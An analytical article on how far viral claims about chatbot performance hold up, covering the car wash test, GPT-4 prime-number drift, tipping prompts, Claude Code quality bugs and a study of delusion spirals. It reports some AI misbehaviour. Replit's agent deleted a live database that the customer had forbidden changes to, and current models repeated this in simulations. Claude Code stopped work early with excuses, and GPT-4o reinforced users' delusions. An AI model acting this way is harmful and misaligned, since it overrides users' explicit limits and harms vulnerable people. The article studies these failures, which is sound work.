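*The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, reports 89 single runs collected in ordinary chat apps by May 2026. The prompt begins "My car is dirty" and puts the car wash 100 feet away. Of these runs, 34 (38%) failed. With thinking off, four OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. The identical text is unlikely to be a coincidence, and chorrocks suggests that the four models share one way of producing the answer. If so, their four failures count as one. A lack of reasoning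 may also explain why GPT-5.2 scored zero out of ten in Opper's test, since Opper used the default settings, which may allow little reasoning.

Other conclusions from the 89 runs are weaker. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, which chorrocks attributes to an update. But a model with a pass rate of 0.5 would fail and then pass 25% of the time without an update. Mistral's chatbot went from two correct answers in three modes to none after a new model replaced the old one. A difference of that size has a p-value of 0.4. GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft Copilot. The Copilot prompt also told the model not to search the web or the user's files, so either the app or the prompt could explain the difference.

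Chris Hay of IBM says in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. Opper's results partly support him. Grok 4.1 got eight of ten right with reasoning and none without it, but Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro got none right.

Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from Reddit. The failures in May show that not every chatbot had learned it by then. However, a correct answer from a model trained after February 2026 is weaker evidence of common sense than one from an earlier model, because the newer model may have seen the solution.

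### Many questions of the same kind

A set of new questions avoids that problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility and numbers that invite a calculation. For example, a user might plan to carry water with a slotted spoon or fill up an electric car at a petrol station. A model passes only if it notices the impossibility and doesn't go along with the plan.

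Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%. These scores don't estimate how often chatbots fail at everyday questions, because the researchers ran each draft question on a strong model, rewrote those it handled too easily, and kept versions that made it fail. They state that the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to measure how common they are. The selection probably also lowers the scores of that strong model and similar models more than the scores of the others.

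The benchmark's 1,145 questions could come from as few as 229 scenarios, because the researchers kept up to five versions of each. Even 229 scenarios can show differences that a single question can't. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 9 points overall, but on questions where a tool lacks something the task needs, GPT-5.5 won by 52.8% to 30.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, which got Opper's question right all ten times, scored 44.5% on SaliTrap.

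In many of the failures, the models had the knowledge they needed. GLM-5.1 went along with the plan in 86% of the cases where it had noticed the problem. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. Short additions to the prompt also raised scores substantially without retraining, much as the STAR steps did for the car wash question.

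## What became of other viral claims when they were rechecked?

The car wash screenshots showed one answer per model, yet most of the contrasts in them held up over ten reruns. Other viral claims held up less well, even though they rested on hundreds of answers. The usual cause was a flaw that more answers could not average out, such as a one-sided set of questions.

### GPT-4 on prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For the first draft, released that July, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The headline of Confino's Fortune article (2023) described a fall from 98% "to just 2%" on a simple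 math problem.

Many users already believed that GPT-4 had gotten worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it. Chance could not explain the drop, since each score had a standard error of less than one point.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University noted that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They also tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on a test made only of primes, and one that always says "composite" scores 0%, although neither can tell the two apart. GPT-3.5, an older model, had switched in the opposite direction, so the same test could have supported a headline about ChatGPT getting smarter.

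Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own and some new tasks. The table shows their revised results next to the original result.

| Test | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | GPT-4 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
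| Code that passes as delivered | GPT-4 | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes after removing extra text | GPT-4 | 52% | 70% |

The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite, so its 51.1% accuracy is about what it would get by always answering "composite". The March version's 84.0% looks like skill, but the two teams disagree about the model's reasoning. For 19,997, it listed every prime that could be a divisor, stated that none divides it and concluded that it is prime. Chen and colleagues count this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model listed the divisors but never did the divisions.

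If the March version did as well on the primes as before, it must have gotten about 70% of Chen and colleagues' composites right, yet it got nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's wrong. The difference may come from how the teams chose their composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and 67% of those are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, including all of these. A model that checked only the last digit, and otherwise guessed "prime", would score about 84% on the revised test, as the March version did. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that GPT-4 had stopped making an easy check and had never been good at recognizing primes.

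The right answer varies between questions in the happy-number test, so a model can't get them all right by repeating one answer. A number is happy if you reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, as with 13 (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). Each of the 500 questions asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, and the prompt told GPT-4 to work step by step. The March version wrote about 2,160 characters on average and the June version 10. Without the step-by-step instruction, accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June.

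So the June version had stopped following an instruction that made a big difference, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a model can do and what it does in response to a particular prompt. They add that the distinction is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working. Anyone who relied on that prompt saw accuracy fall from 84% to 35%.

The drop in the code test came from formatting. The June version wrapped its code in marks that chat apps use for display, and the testing site rejected them. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version 26, a difference with a p-value of about 0.1.

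Chen and colleagues also compared a version with itself, which viral posts rarely do. When they asked the March version of GPT-3.5 about 1,500 opinion questions twice, 2.8% of its answers changed, and for the June version 7.0% did. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, so the update had a much larger effect than sampling. The paper therefore shows convincingly that the models' behavior changed, but not that they got worse overall. Zou told Scientific American that it is "very difficult to say, in general," whether they had. Even ten thousand primes would have reproduced the first draft's two figures almost exactly, but a few dozen composites would have exposed the problem.

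### ChatGPT's winter break

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from people to slow down before the holidays. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December. According to his post, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, he collected 477 answers for each prompt, and they averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value of about 2 in 10 million.

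Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that answers were 5% shorter in December and called the explanation "not proven". TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* described the model as "about 5% less productive", although Lynch had measured only length, and code that is 5% shorter may be just as good.

Lynch's figures are enough to work out how many answers such a test needs. A p-value that small means the gap of 212 characters is about 5.2 standard errors, so one standard error is about 41 characters. For two averages of 477 answers each, the standard error is the standard deviation of a single answer times √(2/477), so that standard deviation is about 630 characters, or 15% of the average length. Miller's rule, 16 × variance / gap², then gives the number of answers needed per month for 80% power.

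| Difference in average length | Answers needed for each month |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 5% | 144 |
| 2.5% | 576 |
| 1% | 3,600 |

Lynch therefore had more than three times as many answers as he needed to detect a 5% difference. Someone who compared one December answer with one May answer would have found the December one longer about 40% of the time.

*Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Ian Arawjo, a Harvard researcher, argued that the t-test was invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow a bell curve. He found no significant difference with a test suited to such data.

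Arawjo's objection to the t-test is the weaker of his two points. The test needs the averages to follow a bell curve, and averages of 477 answers nearly always do, even when individual lengths are lopsided. His finding of no difference matters more, but van der Watt doesn't say how many answers Arawjo compared or whether they were new. A comparison of 50 answers for each month would miss a difference as large as Lynch's about 60% of the time, and a comparison of 144 would miss it about 20% of the time. However, TechRadar mentions one report of a successful rerun.

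Lynch's p-value makes sampling variation an implausible explanation, but it doesn't show that winter was the cause. If he collected one month's answers after the other's, a change in the service could look like an effect of the date. The two system prompts also differed in wording, which could by itself have changed the length of the answers. To show that December matters, a tester would have to try all twelve months on several tasks and find that the winter months stand out, but Lynch's 954 answers cover one task and two months.

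### Tips and threats

On December 1, 2023, a programmer who posts as Thebes announced that offering ChatGPT a tip "actually works". Thebes had taken one coding request, added a sentence either refusing to tip or offering $20 or $200 for a perfect solution, and collected five answers to each version. Answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 offer, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 2% shorter with the no-tip sentence, according to Mashable's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*.

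If the lengths of Thebes's answers varied as much as Lynch's did, the gap between two averages of five answers has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. The 13-point gap between the $200 offer and no tip is then 1.4 standard errors, and two identical prompts would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. Thebes would have needed about 21 answers to each version to detect a gap that size reliably.

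The claim also grew stronger as it spread. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* presented longer answers as more accurate, though Thebes hadn't tested accuracy. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported on a study of 26 prompting strategies in which tips improved response quality by "up to" 45%. An "up to" figure is the largest of several, so it tends to overstate what a user should expect.

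The advice to tell a chatbot "This is very important to my career" comes from a 2023 study that claimed a relative improvement of 115% from emotional phrases. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) found that this figure was based on the best of the 11 phrases. When the study's own results were averaged over all the phrases, the improvement was 2.58%.

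They then tested the advice themselves on six models, adding a randomly chosen phrase to each of 750 questions they had checked by hand. The average gain was 1%, which wasn't significant. Telling the model to be an expert also gained 1%. Telling it to think step by step gained nothing, although an earlier study had reported an average gain of about 36% from that instruction. Repeating the question helped significantly, but only in Meta's Llama 3 models.

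These reruns used newer models and different questions, so they show that the advice no longer helps much but don't rule out that it once did. Newer models often work step by step without being told to, so the instruction adds little. The 115% figure, however, was misleading even for the original models.

Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2024), had popularized tipping language models with a demonstration and had "a strong hunch" that it works. To test it, he asked GPT-3.5 for stories of exactly 200 characters and generated 100 for each of 18 incentives. The rewards ranged from a $500 tip to world peace, and the penalties from a fine to death. With most of the incentives, story lengths did not differ significantly from those without one.

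A few of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, but with that many comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60% even if no incentive works. Woolf declined to count those few as evidence. He then had GPT-4 write one short news article for each of 100 combinations of rewards and penalties, and grade them. The grades showed no visible pattern, and one of the best went to an article written with neither a tip nor a threat. He called the overall result inconclusive.

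The largest test is the third in the Wharton School's series of prompting reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had remarked that models tend to do better if you threaten them. The Wharton team compared a plain prompt with eight others, which included:

- a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars
- a threat to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR
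- a story about a mother who needs money for cancer treatment
- an email warning that the model will be shut down if it fails

Five models from Google and OpenAI answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times with every prompt at temperature 1, for a total of about 335,000 answers.

Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four, so some prompts had an effect, but most of the effects were small and no prompt helped the models consistently. The email sharply lowered the scores of the Gemini models, which sometimes replied to it instead of answering the question. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points. With 2,500 answers for each prompt, that gain is too large to be due to chance, but the other four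 models showed no comparable gain.

Results on individual questions moved much more, by as much as 36 points up and 35 points down. The Wharton team concludes that prompts can have large, unpredictable effects on single questions. That may be true, and their first report found gaps of up to 60 points with 100 runs per question. But the swings in this study are weak evidence for it, because each prompt was run only 25 times per question. If a model has a 50% chance of passing a question, two sets of 25 runs with the same prompt would differ by 36 points or more about 1.5% of the time. The study has nearly 12,000 combinations of question, prompt and model, so if only a tenth of them had pass rates near 50%, chance would produce about 18 swings that large. Rerunning the questions with the largest swings would show how much of each swing is real.

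None of these tests repeated Thebes's measurement, the length of an answer to a coding request, so it is still unclear whether tips make such answers longer. The more popular claim, that tips make answers better, has little support.

### Claude Opus 4.6 "nerfed"

In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, posted "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED", meaning that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model. The model's accuracy on BridgeMind's test of hallucinations (made-up claims) had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% within a week, and its rank from second to tenth. Okoth (2026) reports the post and a reply by the computer scientist Paul Calcraft in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*.

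Calcraft noticed that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, a total loss of about an eighth of one task's full score. He attributed most of that change to a single made-up claim and added that BridgeMind hadn't repeated any of the runs.

If the 85.4% and the 68.3% use the same scoring, the 24 new tasks averaged 64%, so the test had become harder. A fall in rank would be informative only if the other models had also taken the longer test. BridgeMind gives 83.3% for the first test and Calcraft gives 87.6%, apparently for the same six tasks. They may have used different measures.

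Six tasks would have been too few even without the change. If each task is scored right or wrong, 83.3% is five out of six, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 99.6%. Detecting a real fall from 83.3% to 68.3% with 80% power takes about 124 tasks per test if each test uses different tasks.

Calcraft's reply invalidates BridgeMind's evidence but doesn't show that Claude was as good as before. Developers had been complaining about Claude since February, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort level to medium and has confirmed separate faults in Claude Code. A tester who suspects such a change needs results from the same tasks under the old settings. Researchers could settle much of the GPT-4 dispute because OpenAI still offered the March version and Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and answers. If a company doesn't keep a model's old settings available, nobody can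 go back and run the missing 24 tasks under them.

### How often do viral claims fail?

Nobody seems to have rerun a sample of viral chatbot comparisons, so the share that would hold up is unknown. In the closest study, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports that AI agents caused harm and used language models to check each one against the most detailed source available.

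| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Correct after a change, usually to a number, date or model name | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

One of the two contradicted reports was a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

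Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline simulations. Nearly all had a matching version without the hazard reported as the cause. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database while the customer had forbidden changes. The agent's routine tests use the live database in the simulation and a temporary one in the matching version. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions where tests used the live database and in none of the 15 where they used the temporary one.

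Five current models tried each of the 108 simulations three times. Two simulations had no usable matching version. In the remaining 106, the models repeated the harm at least once in 55 but not in the other 51. Older or weaker models then reproduced it in 23 of those 51, and another 16 reproduced it after the researchers changed the simulation, for example by giving the agent more turns. Together these make 94 of 106, the headline figure of 89%.

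The 89% is a generous measure, because one harmful session was enough to count. An agent that causes harm in 5% of sessions has a 54% chance of doing so at least once in 15 sessions. Across all the simulations with the hazard, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% without it. So the reports were mostly right that agents can do these things, but the agents usually didn't. Even in the 51 simulations without harm, the true harm rate could be as high as about 20%, because each had only 15 sessions.

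These rates probably don't apply to chatbot screenshots. The researchers preferred incidents with the strongest evidence, many of which had a company's confirmation or a published security notice. A deleted database also leaves traces that others can check, while a chat answer usually leaves only the screenshot.

Famous rechecks are not a representative sample of viral claims, because people recheck claims they already doubt. Suppose 100 claims go viral and 40 of them are false. If skeptics recheck 30% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, they will test 12 false claims and 3 true ones, and 80% of the rechecked claims will fail. The cases in the table below were selected in a similar way, since each one drew enough attention for someone to test it and write up the result. They show how a claim can go wrong, but not how common each kind of error is.

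| Claim | What it rested on | What the recheck found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo writes less in December | One task, two dates, 477 answers for each | No significant difference in Arawjo's test, though one rerun reportedly succeeded | Disputed |
| Tips and threats make answers better | One coding request, five answers per offer, measuring only length | No consistent gain in accuracy across five models | Vanished |
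| Emotional phrases improve results by 115% | The best of 11 phrases | 2.58% averaged over all the phrases, and 1% in a new test | Shrank |
| GPT-4 can no longer recognize primes | 500 questions with the same right answer | 84.0% to 51.1% after adding composites, instead of 97.6% to 2.4% | Shrank |
| One chatbot beats another on the car wash question | One answer per model | The same model was ahead after ten reruns in 90% of contrasts | Held |
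| Replit's agent deleted a live database | One incident, which Replit's CEO confirmed | Current models did the same in about half of simulated sessions | Held |
| GPT-4 got worse at writing code | 50 problems, with code tested exactly as delivered | 52% to 70% without the extra formatting | Measured something else |
| Anthropic weakened Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 tasks compared with 30 | 87.6% to 85.4% on the six shared tasks | Measured something else |

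## When were the complaints right and the rechecks wrong?

Some complaints about language models were true even though the first tests found nothing wrong. Anthropic documented two such cases, in September 2025 and April 2026, after users reported that Claude had gotten worse. Both times it wrote that the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback.

### Three bugs in August 2025

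Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first wave of complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

| Fault | Dates | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 to mid-September | Worse answers |
| A wrong setting on some servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
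| A fast method of finding the likeliest tokens sometimes lost the likeliest one | Late August to September 4 or 12, depending on the model | Odd or wrong choices of words |

The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A small share of misrouted messages can affect many people if each sends many messages. If 1% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 36 has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

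The errors were concentrated among some users, however, because routing was "sticky". Once a request reached a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. Some users got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing unusual, and both groups described their experience accurately.

The token-selection bug was harder to diagnose. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

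Anthropic's usual checks missed these problems for weeks. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token didn't always lower the score. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Reports rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them to the routing change made that day.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

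The second wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, and Anthropic first defended its choices. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads the product, said the company had lowered the default effort because users found that Claude used too many tokens. The lower default could not explain every complaint, because Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set the effort to its maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy".

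On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named three separate causes.

| Change | Dates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude reasoned less unless the user raised the setting |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its choices |
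| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer | April 16 to April 20 | One evaluation fell by 3% |

The effort setting and the deletion bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the instruction to be brief also affected the new Opus 4.7. None of the changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude.

Each change got past Anthropic's checks in a different way. Tests had shown that medium effort made answers slightly less intelligent but much faster, so the company knew about the loss and misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and staff took more than a week to find its cause. They had trouble reproducing the bug because an internal experiment interfered and a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most sessions.

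Several weeks of tests showed no visible loss from the instruction to be brief. Engineers found the 3% drop only after they used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error, and with many lines and many evaluations, a score can fall by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If 3% means a fall in the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.77, detecting it takes about 2,900 unpaired runs of each version of the prompt, far more than a user could check by hand.

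### How good was the users' own evidence?

The most detailed case against Claude Code came from a user's logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD. A version posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 sessions. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between January 30 and February 12 but 2.0 between March 8 and March 23, and reading less before changing code is a plausible sign of worse work.

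InfoQ finds that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. The dates match less well. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the period from February 13 to March 7, and the earliest of the three changes came on March 4. More than 80% of the decline had therefore appeared by that period, most of which came before any fault that Anthropic has confirmed.

The user's work had changed too. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more in early March. Based on the percentages in the analysis, there were roughly 1,200 edits in the early period and 14,900 in the later one. A script that caught excuses such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but the user wrote it in response to those excuses, so the lack of earlier hits is weak evidence that the excuses were new.

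Claude wrote the analysis, which attributes the decline to a hidden cut in the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that Anthropic had stopped displaying the reasoning but had not reduced it. The complaint that Claude Code had gotten worse was right for March and April. The cause of the February decline in these logs is still unclear.

Other evidence from the time is weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the security firm Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Differences that small are little evidence of a decline, and they are differences between models, while Anthropic's faults were in the product around them. The head of another security firm said his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality by tracking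 defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan doesn't give the number of tasks.

### Why a user can notice what a test misses

If a fault hits 5% of requests and halves their pass rate from 0.8 to 0.4, the average pass rate falls to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.78. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the difference between 0.80 and 0.78 with 80% power takes about 6,500 runs of each version.

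If the fault affects every request a user makes, their pass rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Detecting that drop takes about 20 runs before and 20 after, or 25 each with the correction for small samples. A programmer may give Claude Code that many tasks in a day or two. The table uses the same invented pass rates for other shares of affected requests, including the 0.8% and 16% that Anthropic reported for the routing fault.

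| Share of requests with the fault | Average pass rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.400 | 20 |
| 16% | 0.736 | 680 |
| 5% | 0.780 | 6,500 |
| 0.8% | 0.797 | 247,000 |

Halving the share of affected requests roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect a fault. A benchmark that asks both versions the same questions needs fewer runs, but a fault in 0.8% of requests would still be very hard to find. The practical remedy is to identify the affected requests and test them separately, which requires a clue about what they have in common.

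Complaints can reveal a fault that only slightly lowers the average pass rate. Suppose a tool has 1,000 users and 2% of them complain on an ordinary day, which makes about 20 complaints with a standard deviation of 4.4. A sticky fault then makes every request from 50 users fail, and 40% of those users complain. The expected total rises to 39, more than four standard deviations above normal, even though the average pass rate has dropped by only two points.

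Real complaints aren't independent, because one viral post prompts others to look for faults or to blame the company for an ordinary bad answer. Complaints can surge without any fault, so a company can't detect faults just by counting posts. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the 2026 faults.

### Rechecks on another day, in another place

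A recheck can also test the wrong thing, even with plenty of runs. The table shows which of the three Claude Code faults a careful tester could have found, assuming default settings and the version current on that date.

| Recheck | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the API, any date | No | No | No |
| New conversation in Claude Code, March 15 | Yes | No | No |
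| Conversation resumed after a two-hour break, April 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any conversation in Claude Code, April 12 | No | No | No |
| New conversation in Claude Code, April 18 | No | No | Yes |

Someone who read the complaints in early April and reran a prompt on April 12 would have found the product working normally. Anthropic had already reversed the effort change and fixed the deletion bug, and it did not add the instruction to be brief until four days later. Even a thousand runs on April 12 would have given the same result.

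The deletion bug also shows a weakness in the standard advice to start a fresh conversation for every run, because the bug involved earlier messages. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time prompting in sessions he has left for an hour or more than in recent ones, and he had 11 such sessions open when he wrote. He doesn't claim to have noticed the bug, but it could have affected more than half of his work without affecting someone who always starts a new conversation.

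API results are a poor substitute for chatbot results for a similar reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* concludes that apparent declines in a model often come from the tools or infrastructure around it. Both Anthropic cases fit this pattern, but a few confirmed cases can't show how common it is.

### One model name, two opposite results

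The most direct comparison of a chatbot with its API is *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to people who drift into conspiracy theories or delusions. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. For the chat version, research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand.

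Two research assistants marked each reply for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| Model and interface | Harmful behaviors | Helpful behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
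| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 | 3.22 |

For GPT-4o, the 5.3-point gap in harmful behavior between the interfaces is convincing, at about 2.7 standard errors. The differences for GPT-5 are smaller than two standard errors, so with 14 conversations per interface they could be due to chance. OpenAI describes the API versions in this study as matching what ChatGPT uses, but system prompts, safety filters or a switch to another model in sensitive conversations could make the answers differ.

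The same API name also gave opposite results at different times. Spiral-Bench, the benchmark that the study builds on, tested GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after its launch. On the 14 opening messages that both tests used, Spiral-Bench found roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues ran their test in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A GPT-5 model graded both sets of conversations.

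The August conversations came from a different test run, so differences in procedure might explain part of the reversal. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that the procedure was similar and that GPT-5 had changed. A change is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which describes this API name as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. A rerun in October therefore tested a different system from the one people complained about in August, even with the same name and prompt.

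Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the tested system can change the next day. This is too strong for dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed, and the researchers used one as their grader. But most people use chatbots, where they usually can't choose a dated version.

Conversation length also matters. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated the drama to a similar degree for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help for about five turns, then began to escalate around the seventh. Someone who checked a disturbing transcript by pasting in only its first message would probably have seen a sensible reply.

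### When one try is strong evidence

One failure is strong evidence of a fault if the system almost never fails that way when it works normally. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate to 0.6. The likelihood ratio for a fault is then 0.6 divided by the normal failure rate.

| Normal pass rate | Likelihood ratio from one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 60 |

Heavy users may have good grounds for a figure like 0.99, since they have seen the model do the same kind of task hundreds of times. But faults are rare, so even with a high likelihood ratio, one failure may not make a fault probable. If the chance of an active fault on any given day is 1%, a likelihood ratio of 60 raises it to 38%. A second failure on another task that normally works would raise it to 97%, if the two failures are otherwise independent.

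The user also has to pick the task before seeing the result. Someone who gives the model 100 such tasks in a day has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure even when there is no fault.

Stray Thai characters in an answer to an English question are an example of behavior that hardly varies. If a healthy model produces them once in 100,000 answers and a faulty one once in 100, a single case has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which is strong evidence of a fault for the person who received the answer. It is weaker evidence for someone who finds the screenshot online, because a service that gives a million answers a day would produce about ten such cases daily without a fault. Many reports that start in the same week are more convincing than one screenshot.

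Very large differences between models can also show up in one try, as they did for many pairs in the car wash test, but a user can only know that a difference is that large from earlier use or other people's tests.

Inspecting the mechanism can replace a large number of runs. The deletion bug's effect on the answers varied, but it removed reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. An engineer who looked at what Claude Code sent to the model in one such session could have seen that reasoning was missing.

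### When a clean rerun is weak evidence

Suppose the normal pass rate is 0.8, and a skeptic runs a complaining user's prompt ten times and gets eight passes. That result is 28 times as likely if the service is healthy as it is if every request has a pass rate of 0.4, so it is strong evidence against a fault that affects every request.

The same eight passes are only 1.01 times as probable from a healthy service as from one where the fault affects 5% of requests, so the rerun barely changes the odds of an intermittent fault. If the fault depends on something the rerun lacks, such as an old session or the chat app's system prompt, the ratio is exactly 1 and more runs don't change it.

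This doesn't make every complaint true. The claim that a chatbot fails "for some people, sometimes" fits almost any result, so a user who falls back on it is no longer offering evidence. Others can test the complaint if the user supplies the product, version, date, settings and full conversation, so that they can recreate the conditions.

Even an extensive investigation by the developer can miss a fault. In October 2025, OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several smaller problems and shifts in behavior over time, but no large problem that would explain a steady decline. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a fault that had been in the released program since October 1 and that the investigation missed. The environment variables (settings that tell programs where to find things)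 could differ between the commands Codex ran and the user's own shell.

By Fitch's account, the fault gave no obvious error message and appeared only in release builds on computers with certain setups. Fitch reported it in January 2026, along with its cause and steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed that month. Fitch has an interest in the find being seen as important, and nobody has shown how many of the autumn's complaints it explains. But a tester whose computer was set up differently could have run Codex any number of times without encountering the fault.
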